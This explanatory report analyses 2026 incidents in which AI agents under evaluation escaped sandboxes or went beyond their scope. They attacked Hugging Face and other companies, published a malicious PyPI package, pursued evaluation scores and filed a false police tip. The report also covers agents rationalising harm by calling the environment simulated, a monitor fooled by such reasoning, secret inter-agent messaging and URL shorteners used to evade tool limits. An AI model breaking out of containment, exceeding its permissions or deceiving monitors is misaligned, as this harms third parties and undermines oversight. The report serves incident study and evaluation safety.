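The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to others. In one scenario, it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In a separate test, it tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons.

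The model misbehaved more in these simulations after the extra training than before it, and more than Anthropic's public models did. All the models faced the same kind of invented environment, so the environment's flaws alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment supports Anthropic's conclusion that learning to cheat in training can make a model willing to do harm to complete a task.

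This result is weaker evidence of how often such a model would do harm in the real world. It also doesn't show that the public models are safe, since some of Anthropic's production models had already attacked real systems. The flawed model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader, so an evaluator who used only those tests would have missed the problem.

### How often do agents recognise a test?

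Evaluators usually measure recognition by searching the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for remarks that the environment is simulated. This misses some suspicions, because models do not write down everything that affects their choices. The search can also miss remarks that the model did write. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks when searching a whole transcript, because Astra reasoned differently from earlier models, so the team switched to checking each message separately.

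Astra often discussed whether parts of its environment were real, and it correctly pointed out some mistakes. Manual analysis suggested that it did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. To make the simulation more convincing, UK AISI tried giving the model that simulated the environment tools for exact calculations and more chances to revise answers that Astra had caught as wrong. Correcting a transcript makes it look more realistic but may remove the moment when the agent noticed the flaw.

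Evaluators need to know how often an agent mistakes a real system for a simulated one, as well as how often it recognises a test, because an agent that called everything a test would recognise every test. Anthropic measured this in September 2026 using the record of Claude Mythos 5, which had reached the real internet during an evaluation whose prompt said it had no internet access. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the results of 72% of its actions as part of a simulation, and for 27% it did not address whether the results were real. It clearly identified the results as signs of the real internet in three cases, about 1%.

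Recognition affects the result of a test in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent thinks it is in a simulation. Let h₁ be its rate of harm in those runs, and h₂ its rate when it thinks the world is real. Then

observed rate of harm = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂.

Suppose an agent does harm in 30% of test runs and suspects a simulation in half of all test runs. It might do harm at the same rate whatever it believes, or it might do harm in 60% of the runs it thinks are simulated and in none of those it thinks are real. In the second case, the agent seems safe to deploy only if it can tell when its work is real. If it mistook one real run in ten for a simulation, it would do harm in 6% of real runs.

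To tell these two agents apart, evaluators have to change what the agent believes and see whether its actions change as well.

### The objection that nothing in the test is real

One view is that an agent that believes nothing in its environment is real does no wrong by attacking it, just as a pilot who crashes a flight simulator kills nobody and may only be trying something out. On this view, UK AISI's test shows only how Astra plays a hacking game.

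Some evidence supports the objection. Astra sometimes gave the artificial setting as its reason for attacking, and Souly and colleagues accept that this belief may have driven part of its behaviour. The belief may also explain part of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Anthropic found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident only after stating that the environment was simulated.

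One reply is that a model can mistakenly believe it is in a simulation and harm people outside the test. Anthropic showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had recognised about 1% as real.

The comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the evaluators had told it that it had no internet access, context that the separate copies lacked. Anyone who trusts such a statement will read realistic details as signs of a good simulation. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested the assumption after it reached the internet, even though its plan required steps that would be odd in an exercise, such as searching for cryptocurrency.

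An agent may also decide to attack first and then justify the attack by concluding that the environment is simulated. If the belief controlled the behaviour, weakening it should reduce the attacks. Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from two points in its record with new evidence about whether the environment was real. When the model was about to commit to its attack, evidence that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. However, it took the harmful course in about 45% of runs either way.

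When Mythos 5 was told plainly that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet, it did stop using its original route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to carry out the same plan. This is consistent with an agent that avoids harm only when it treats the harm as certain rather than merely possible.

The model's answers to direct questions also suggest that it held this belief partly for convenience. When asked in the usual way, it admitted in 13% of answers that it might be affecting real systems. This rose to 27% when it was told that its operators would not read the reply. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite the risk it had admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged.

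An agent that honestly estimated a 5% chance that its target was real would still have a poor excuse for attacking. If the estimate was right and the agent attacked in 100 such runs, it would hit somebody's real system in about five of them.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence of hidden doubt. The restarts began partway through a record in which the model was already pursuing its goal, so the results may partly reflect persistence. In a related experiment, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of its scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder was three turns old.

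Astra's reasoning has some of the same features. Astra claimed that one string of characters was too short to be genuine, but Souly and colleagues counted the characters and found the length was correct. Astra also attacked a target that it had earlier described as probably real. These are selected examples, and UK AISI did not run an experiment to show whether the belief caused the attacks.

Souly and colleagues also answer the objection in a way that does not depend on what Astra believed. Astra's instructions specified which systems it could attack, and it attacked others. A trainee pilot who ignores the instructor in a simulator has still disobeyed. This answer is strongest for the four runs in which the prompt ruled out everything not listed. It is weaker for the other attacks, because attacks fell sharply after one sentence was added, which suggests that many had come from a self-serving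 reading of an incomplete rule.

A model's convenient belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### Checking simulations against real incidents

The most direct test of a simulation is whether models that do harm in it also do harm outside it, and evaluators can make this comparison in a few cases. UK AISI had run seven models on its cyber ranges with live internet access, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in those runs. Sol's 6.3% rate in the later simulation is therefore not just a product of invented tools. Mythos 5, which had attacked real systems, was also the worst of the models Anthropic tried in simulated copies of those incidents. In one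 copy, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

In both cases, however, the researchers already knew what had gone wrong and designed the simulation to resemble it. Such a simulation is useful for comparing later models, but reproducing a known failure does not prove that the simulation would have predicted it.

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict this behaviour. They had revealed milder forms of the same faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, but not how serious the consequences could be. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and that had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added a misconfigured challenge of this kind to its tests, and expects that other gaps remain.

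## What went wrong when test agents reached real systems in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each found that agents they were testing had acted on computers or websites belonging to outsiders. The announcements came close together and are easy to confuse. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI updated its account to say that incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations, were separate from its own.

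The cases differ first in whether the agents were isolated from real systems. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary that the company had relied on. The tests that Irregular built for Anthropic should have been isolated, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. UK AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, and some of Anthropic's other tests involved ordinary tasks on live websites.

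### OpenAI's agents break out

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, behind controls that it expected to keep them off the internet. The models got past the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI identified an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol as the main driver. It later added that Astra had played no part and that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that the agents also reached other third-party environments.

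The separation between the agents failed too. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to study the agents' behavior. According to Fortune (2026), the resulting 91-page analysis focused on a secret message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

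Running many trials at once is riskier when agents can share what they find. Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%, but the other agents remain contained. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can tell the rest how to escape. The trials are also no longer independent, because an agent's score may reflect what another agent told it.

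Early and later accounts disagreed about the agents' motive. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. A month later METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. On either account the agents were pursuing a score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do. His description is useful evidence against malice because it comes from the company that was attacked, but the agent still had no right to be there.

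OpenAI had reason to doubt the isolation of its tests before July. CyberScoop reports that the company found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios says OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them.

Outside reviewers can confirm only part of this history. OpenAI (2026) noted in an update to its first announcement that it had brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week covers the attack but not the warnings of the preceding two months or the company's later response, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI for information about those.

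### The tests Irregular built for Anthropic

In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag challenge that Irregular had built. In the prompts, Anthropic told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic says neither company knew this was false, and it blames a misunderstanding between them for the open connection. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

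Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and initially reported three incidents across six of them. Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that a real company's website also used. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

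In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the later part of these attacks, the model was therefore mistaken about whether it had permission, not about whether the company was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

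In another incident, an internal research model began by spending a long time testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It could not reach its target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it noticed that the system it had entered had no connection with the challenge and decided that the target was real.

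Anthropic presented this in July as an encouraging sign because the newest of the three models had behaved best. Anthropic was less sure by September, after researchers restarted that model from points in the same record and it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Its original decision to stop may have been luck, and a single run is weak evidence of a trend across models.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. This incident brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's preliminary assessment is that it was no more severe than the others.

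### A package that nobody could recall

Claude Mythos 5 caused the remaining incident, the clearest example of an action that evaluators could not reverse. As part of its attack on a fictional company, it published a malicious package on the PyPI software index. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it.

One of the 15 belonged to a security company, whose scanner leaked credentials when it ran the package. Claude used them to get into the company's live database. Neither restoring the test machines nor removing the package could undo this.

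Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the count of 15 overstates the harm to ordinary users. But anyone could have installed the package during that hour, so the damage could easily have been greater. The attack ended because the session timed out while Claude was preparing a second package, not because a person or monitor stopped it.

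Claude reached the real internet at about its 30th action, decided to publish a package by about the 70th, and published it at around the 1,400th. In between, it spent much of its time trying to register accounts and also tried to get money. Someone following the record live would have had more than a thousand actions in which to stop the run. The runs in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is long for a person to watch but gives an automated monitor ample time to raise an alarm.

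### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI had deliberately connected its cyber ranges to the internet, so it knew its agents could reach it. In its incident report, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so some agents went beyond their scope more than once. Some of these actions targeted real people. Besides the two by GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 took a series of them, again without its cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic.

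With the network open, UK AISI's test depended on the agents staying within their scope, and in about one run in 12 they did not. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, partly because UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions, a broader category than break-ins. Anthropic's total also includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and nobody has published in how many of those runs Claude found a connection. Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts.

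Nobody had falsely told the agents at UK AISI that they had no internet access. A false statement in the prompt therefore cannot explain what happened there, though it is a large part of the explanation for the Irregular incidents.

### Ordinary tasks on live websites

On 9 October Anthropic reported a milder group of cases, some from evaluations and some from its staff's own use of Claude. Most had nothing to do with hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

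- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting data that required an access token or a fee;
- using outside services to get around limits on Claude's own web tool.

In these cases the agent often had a legitimate reason to visit the site, and its mistake was to go from reading or practising to doing something with consequences. For example, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice form failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form on the government's website. It did this several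 times in the same evaluation.

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A cautious person could make the same mistake on a badly designed site.

The case that drew the most attention also involved Haiku 4.5. On 18 July the model had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember somebody matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank.

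According to Search Engine Journal, Claude's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic says the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to deceive anybody, though further analysis may change this view. The explanation is plausible given the task, but an investigator would still have received a witness statement with nothing to mark it as an example.

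The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police told reporters they had found no unauthorised access to their systems. The police located the submission in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

### How long did anyone take to notice?

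| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI told the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic found them on 24 July, the day after it began a review | Irregular and the affected organisations from 27 July; the public on 30 July |
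| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic found it in August | The public on 9 September, by which time Anthropic had notified all affected parties |
| UK AISI's tests | By July | UK AISI found the actions in July | The public on 4 August |
| The false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic found it on 28 September | The police on 7 October; the public on 9 October |

After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some of OpenAI's credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI learned from the conversation that its own agents had carried out the attack Hugging Face was investigating.

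OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Staff found three incidents within a day of starting to search the transcripts, so the months of delay came from not having looked. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The search was also incomplete, because the AI agents Anthropic used to find runs that might have had internet access missed one set. The company discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR. By then, the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. An outside review helped uncover it before METR began its investigation.

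Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe or worse.

Anthropic found the police tip less than three weeks after publishing that result. The two findings are compatible, because the September result ruled out only cases comparable to the break-ins, and Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe. But a company that sorts its transcripts by severity will find the milder cases last, and the people affected may disagree about which cases matter most.

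Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false homicide tip and another nine to notify the police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police department as calling the delay "unacceptable". In July, Anthropic had told Irregular and begun contacting the three affected organisations within three days of finding the break-ins. Anthropic eventually briefed the White House on the October cases that touched government websites and notified each federal, state and local agency involved.

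An expert on AI systems told Reuters that he suspected leading companies had had other incidents that they had not detected or not disclosed, according to Mint. The January case makes undetected incidents plausible. There is less support in these cases for the suspicion that companies are hiding known incidents, because most of the later discoveries came from the companies' own reviews.

### Anthropic's three readings

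Anthropic changed its explanation of the Irregular incidents twice in six weeks. On 30 July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". *Alignment* means that a model's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. On this first reading, Claude had behaved much as instructed. Its developers had told it to attack a system and wrongly assured it that every system was simulated, so it had some reason to treat real companies as targets.

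Even in July, the company thought that the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing its package fell short of good behaviour, whatever the model believed, and that a human participant would probably have realised this was no longer just an exercise.

By 31 August, Anthropic described a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. The alignment failures were motivated reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence so that it could keep believing it was in a simulation, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still held that the test had contributed by giving Claude false information about the network and by using a real company's name for an invented one.

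On 9 September the company withdrew part of its first account. It said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. Its later experiments with Mythos 5 gave it good reason to reconsider, because evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote much more than how it acted.

In another of those experiments, researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The figure had dropped to around 15% by about the 250th action and was near zero when the package went online. Signs that the internet was real kept accumulating during this decline, so the evidence alone cannot explain it.

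The answers are still an imperfect guide to what the model "thought" during the original run. Anthropic found that they varied with the wording of the question and shifted abruptly after the harness replaced older parts of the record with a summary. The company also used other language models to classify many of the results. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

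Some coverage kept to the earlier explanation. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) wrote on 10 September that the environment had lied to the model by accident "and the model believed it". This describes the start of each run reasonably well, but it does not fit the later stages of the Opus 4.7 runs. For Mythos 5, Stan asserted what Anthropic had just said it could no longer claim.

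Dubach argues that OpenAI's corrections do not mean public reporting failed, and that silently changing its claims would be the real failure. A dated correction lets readers see what the company knew at the time. The same argument applies to Anthropic's revised explanation, although many people will have read only the more reassuring first version.

### Security, alignment or slow response?

OpenAI's account changed in a similar way. OpenAI at first stressed that the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. In August it concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The two explanations are consistent, because an agent that breaks into other people's computers is misaligned even if it is trying to do its task.

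In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), outside security advisers at IANS mainly criticise the gaps in monitoring and governance that allowed OpenAI to miss the warning signs. They also think OpenAI's report left open what standards the whole industry should adopt. OpenAI partly conceded the first criticism in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which includes a plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response.

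These explanations cover different parts of an incident: an open or broken boundary explains how an agent could reach outsiders, the model's tendencies explain why it attacked them, and weak monitoring explains why nobody stopped it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended, but it also says that Claude ought to behave properly when other protections fail. Both claims can be true, and whether someone calls the incidents operational or behavioural depends partly on who they think should have prevented them.

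In the UK AISI case, agents went out of scope even though the network worked as its designers intended, so poor isolation does not fully explain what went wrong. The models' tendencies do not fully explain it either, because the institute's later simulation of GPT-6 Astra showed that one extra sentence about scope could prevent most attacks.

Irregular's part in the dispute is harder to assess. It worked with Anthropic on the July review and began its own investigation. Anthropic wrote that better checks on either side could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that it would approach the repairs as if it were wholly responsible. That is a sensible attitude for a company that wants to fix its procedures, but outsiders can learn little from it about which company made the mistake.

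OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Anthropic tested the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 on its three main incidents and found they would have blocked all three. A separate set of classifiers, used when its coding product works autonomously, would have blocked two. These results suggest that ordinary customers were in less danger than the incidents imply, although the results cover only known cases.

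### Tasks that could not be finished

Many of the cases began with an obstacle. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, and the internal research model could not reach its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort its task. In the October cases, a university's tool returned an error and a practice form did not load. Anthropic calls most of the October behaviour *persistence*, in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. It says that many of those cases started with unclear or impossible tasks.

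Capture-the-flag tests reward persistence, because the agent has to keep trying after its first ideas fail. Anthropic notes that cyber evaluations favour creative ways around obstacles and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Without a clear limit on where the agent may go, it is therefore hard to separate the skill being measured from the behaviour that caused the incidents.

It is less certain why the models persist to the point of harming strangers. In August, Anthropic suspected that some training environments had contributed because they let models cheat or made cheating the only way to succeed. Its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about these environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. But when the company examined its training data in September, it could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in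 training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and the tendency had generally declined in newer production models.

The police tip does not fit this pattern, because the form worked and Claude completed the task it had set itself without meeting an obstacle. The fault was in the test, which let an agent invent tasks for random live websites and left submitting a form off its list of forbidden actions.

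### How serious was the harm?

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact. The Philadelphia police accept that their safeguards limited the effect of the false tip, but they still consider it serious that an AI system presented invented information as coming from someone with knowledge of a homicide. Hindustan Times also reports that the police demanded that Anthropic prevent its systems from affecting the city's systems without the city's knowledge.

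The police have a good argument, because the evaluators did little to keep the impact low. A spam filter on the tip site stopped the false statement, and PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package. Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials before OpenAI asked. When outsiders had no such defence, as with the company that Opus 4.7 attacked in four separate runs, the agent got into live data and the victim did not notice.

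## When should a test have live internet access?

Every test agent that affected outsiders in 2026 had either found a way onto the live internet or received access from its evaluators. Blocking access in every test would have protected those outsiders, but it would also have changed what some of the tests could measure.

### What a sealed test can miss

UK AISI gave its agents internet access to measure the most that the models could do. It says that it tests under conditions that reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and a human attacker can go online. Someone breaking into a company can look up the manual for an unfamiliar program, read about a flaw announced last week, or download a tool instead of writing one. An agent that can't do these things may get stuck at a step that would delay a real attacker for only a few minutes. The agents also needed access to download tools for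 the task. Many other evaluators also allowed internet access at the time.

Companies choose safeguards partly based on these scores. If an agent fails an offline test that it would have passed with internet access, its developer may release it with too little protection.

Many ordinary tasks also need the web. If an agent will be used to search for current information and fill in forms, its tests should cover both. According to Anthropic, as reported by Search Engine Journal, the public web-search benchmarks that developers use to compare models run on the live internet by default. A developer that tests offline cannot compare its score directly with those of its competitors.

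The best argument for live access is that it let UK AISI discover behaviour more serious than it had anticipated. Its agents invented people to pressure a software maintainer. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The institute probably would not have built a simulation to look for behaviour it did not expect. Its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra came afterwards and copied the real events.

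Most of these arguments support only limited access. An agent can download tools from a short list of approved sites, and it can read a manual without being able to post anything. The only argument for unrestricted access is that it might reveal unexpected behaviour, but people outside the test would then be exposed to that behaviour.

A live connection can also make a score less accurate. Agents sometimes find a benchmark's answers online, as one of Anthropic's models did in early 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic responded by urging researchers to treat protecting evaluations as a continuing contest with the model, which no single design decision can settle. The web changes over time, so two models tested a month apart may face different tasks, and evaluators cannot reset it between runs. When UK AISI's later agents picked up what an earlier one had left, their runs were no longer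 independent.

A test with live internet access can correct a sealed test's underestimate of an agent's ability, but it can also overstate that ability. To find out how much a sealed test misses, evaluators could run the same tasks with and without a connection, then read the transcripts for the tasks the agent completed only with one.

### People who never agreed to take part

Professional security testers get the owner's permission before they attack a system, but an agent on the open internet can reach millions of systems whose owners have given none. Diario TI, in a Spanish-language commentary on an article by Ava Callegari, argues that the need for realism does not entitle evaluators to experiment on other people's infrastructure or contact people who don't know about the test. It acknowledges that giving up such tests would mean deploying the models with less information.

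UK AISI found no evidence that its agents' actions led to real-world harm, but a volunteer had to examine malicious code and argue with fictitious people. A defender of tests with live internet access could say that the public gains from knowing what these models do. That might justify a small risk to outsiders if the evaluators watched every run closely and could stop it at once.

In practice, evaluators have been slow to notice agents' unsanctioned actions. UK AISI's agents took theirs between 25 and 28 July, and the institute learned of them only on 28 July, after its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, so most of the delay was in detection. An agent that used only ordinary connections might not have set off the alarm. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in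 and more than two months to find the false police tip.

Outsiders prevented the worst outcomes in UK AISI's tests. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. The institute says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

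It also admits that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Permission for live access should probably expire with each new model, because the new model may be able to register an account and hold a convincing conversation when its predecessor could do neither.

### Designs between sealed and open

Diario TI proposes increasing access in stages. Evaluators would start with simulated networks and copies of services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and human approval for any action that changes something.

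Suppose an agent has to find a town's rules on garden sheds and send a question to the planning office. Four test designs would let it do different parts of the job.

With **recorded copies of websites**, the agent could search saved pages and read the rules, as OpenAI's models do in their offline store. No request would reach the town, and every model would see the same pages, which would make comparisons fairer. The agent could not send its question unless the evaluators had also built a simulated form. If it looked for the rules on an unsaved page, it would get an error, so a resourceful agent might score worse than one that took the obvious route.

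Recorded pages can still reveal some bad behaviour. In one of Anthropic's October cases, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. A recorded copy of the map could include the same file. The query would fail, but the transcript would show the attempt.

Evaluators can limit live access to an allowlist of targets whose owners have consented. If the planning office had agreed, the agent could use its real website and staff could answer the question. In a hacking test, the agent would face real software with real defences, and possibly a security team that responds. Evaluators could set up the allowlist in Hawk. According to METR, all Hawk sandboxes reach outside hosts from one shared public address, so a target's owner could recognise METR's traffic but could not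 tell one run from another by the address alone.

The owner of a website can't consent for everyone who uses it. GitHub, where UK AISI's agent submitted its malicious code, could agree to a test without any of the maintainers knowing, so an allowlist that let agents post to GitHub would not have protected them. An allowlist also shows little about how an agent treats strangers, because the network blocks connections to sites that aren't on the list. The record would show attempted connections, but a few refusals would reveal the boundary to the agent.

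With read-only access, the agent could read the town's current website but could not submit the form. This suits tests of research skill and avoids the problem of missing pages, but the restriction is hard to enforce strictly. METR warns that Hawk's limits on request methods do not control what a host does when it receives a request. On some sites, opening a link is enough to confirm a booking or cancel a subscription.

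Agents may also work around the limits on a reading tool. Anthropic limited the length of URLs that some of its fetch tools accept, to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks, in which a request carries commands to the server. Several models, including Claude Opus 5, used free link-shortening services to get around this limit.

An agent can exceed its permission just by reading data. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) describes how Claude got past a paywall to reach the state's aggregate voter counts. The data were public and Claude changed no records, so a rule against changing anything would not have covered this.

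Evaluators could require human approval before any outward action. The agent could write its question to the planning office, and a reviewer would read it before it went out. Evaluators would learn exactly what the agent meant to send to a real office, but if the reviewer refused to send it, that would change the situation they wanted to study, as with the queue for the shop's emails.

The main difficulty with having reviewers approve requests is the workload. If each of UK AISI's 122 runs had produced 50 requests and a reviewer had spent two minutes on each request, reviewing them would have taken about 200 hours. Reviewers who approve thousands of harmless requests are likely to start approving them without reading. Evaluators can reduce the load by reviewing only requests that change something, but they then have to sort the requests correctly, a problem that read-only access shares.

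Diario TI argues that the team trying to measure a model's maximum capability should not decide alone whether a connection or an outside action remains acceptable, because that team has an interest in letting the run continue.

### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

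On 31 August Anthropic announced that outside evaluations had resumed under a set of practices. It asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them internally. They apply to cyber-related evaluations that partners run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, but not to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

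The sandbox has no internet access by default, and partners have to verify this before every evaluation. The Irregular incidents show why, since both companies believed the environment was closed and neither had checked well enough to find out it was open.

Partners should then have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox has no internet access during this check and ideally sits inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape leads only into another closed environment.

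Anthropic recommends testing at length whether the agent can escape, because an evaluation may include hundreds or thousands of runs. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 500 chance of escaping on each attempt. Ten trial attempts would reveal the weakness only about 2% of the time (1 − 0.998^10), but an evaluation of 500 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.998^500). The trial is somewhat better than this comparison suggests, because the evaluators tell the agent to look for a way out, while an agent in the evaluation may never try.

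Partners must also confirm that the task is solvable in principle, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to leave the permitted scope. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also left the permitted scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

A solvable task can still be too hard for the model, which leaves the agent in much the same position as if the task had no solution. Evaluators can't avoid setting such tasks, because a test that every model passes does not measure the limit of what models can do. Some tests, such as UK AISI's Zero Energy range, have no planted solution.

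The prompt for every run must state the scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the parts of the network the agent may use. During the run, a monitor given the same scope follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. UK AISI had no monitor built for this purpose, which is one reason its agents could continue for days. For training, Anthropic had to modify its own monitor so that models would not have an incentive to evade it.

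Some evaluations may still need the internet. For these, Anthropic works with the evaluators to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model leaves its scope. The post does not say how Anthropic will check that partners follow the practices.

### Why an instruction is better than a claim

Anthropic asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording describes the environment and can be false, as it was in the Irregular tests.

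Anthropic thinks the false claim may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real. Even if an agent correctly concludes that its evaluators were mistaken, the evaluators have not told it what to do if it has a connection.

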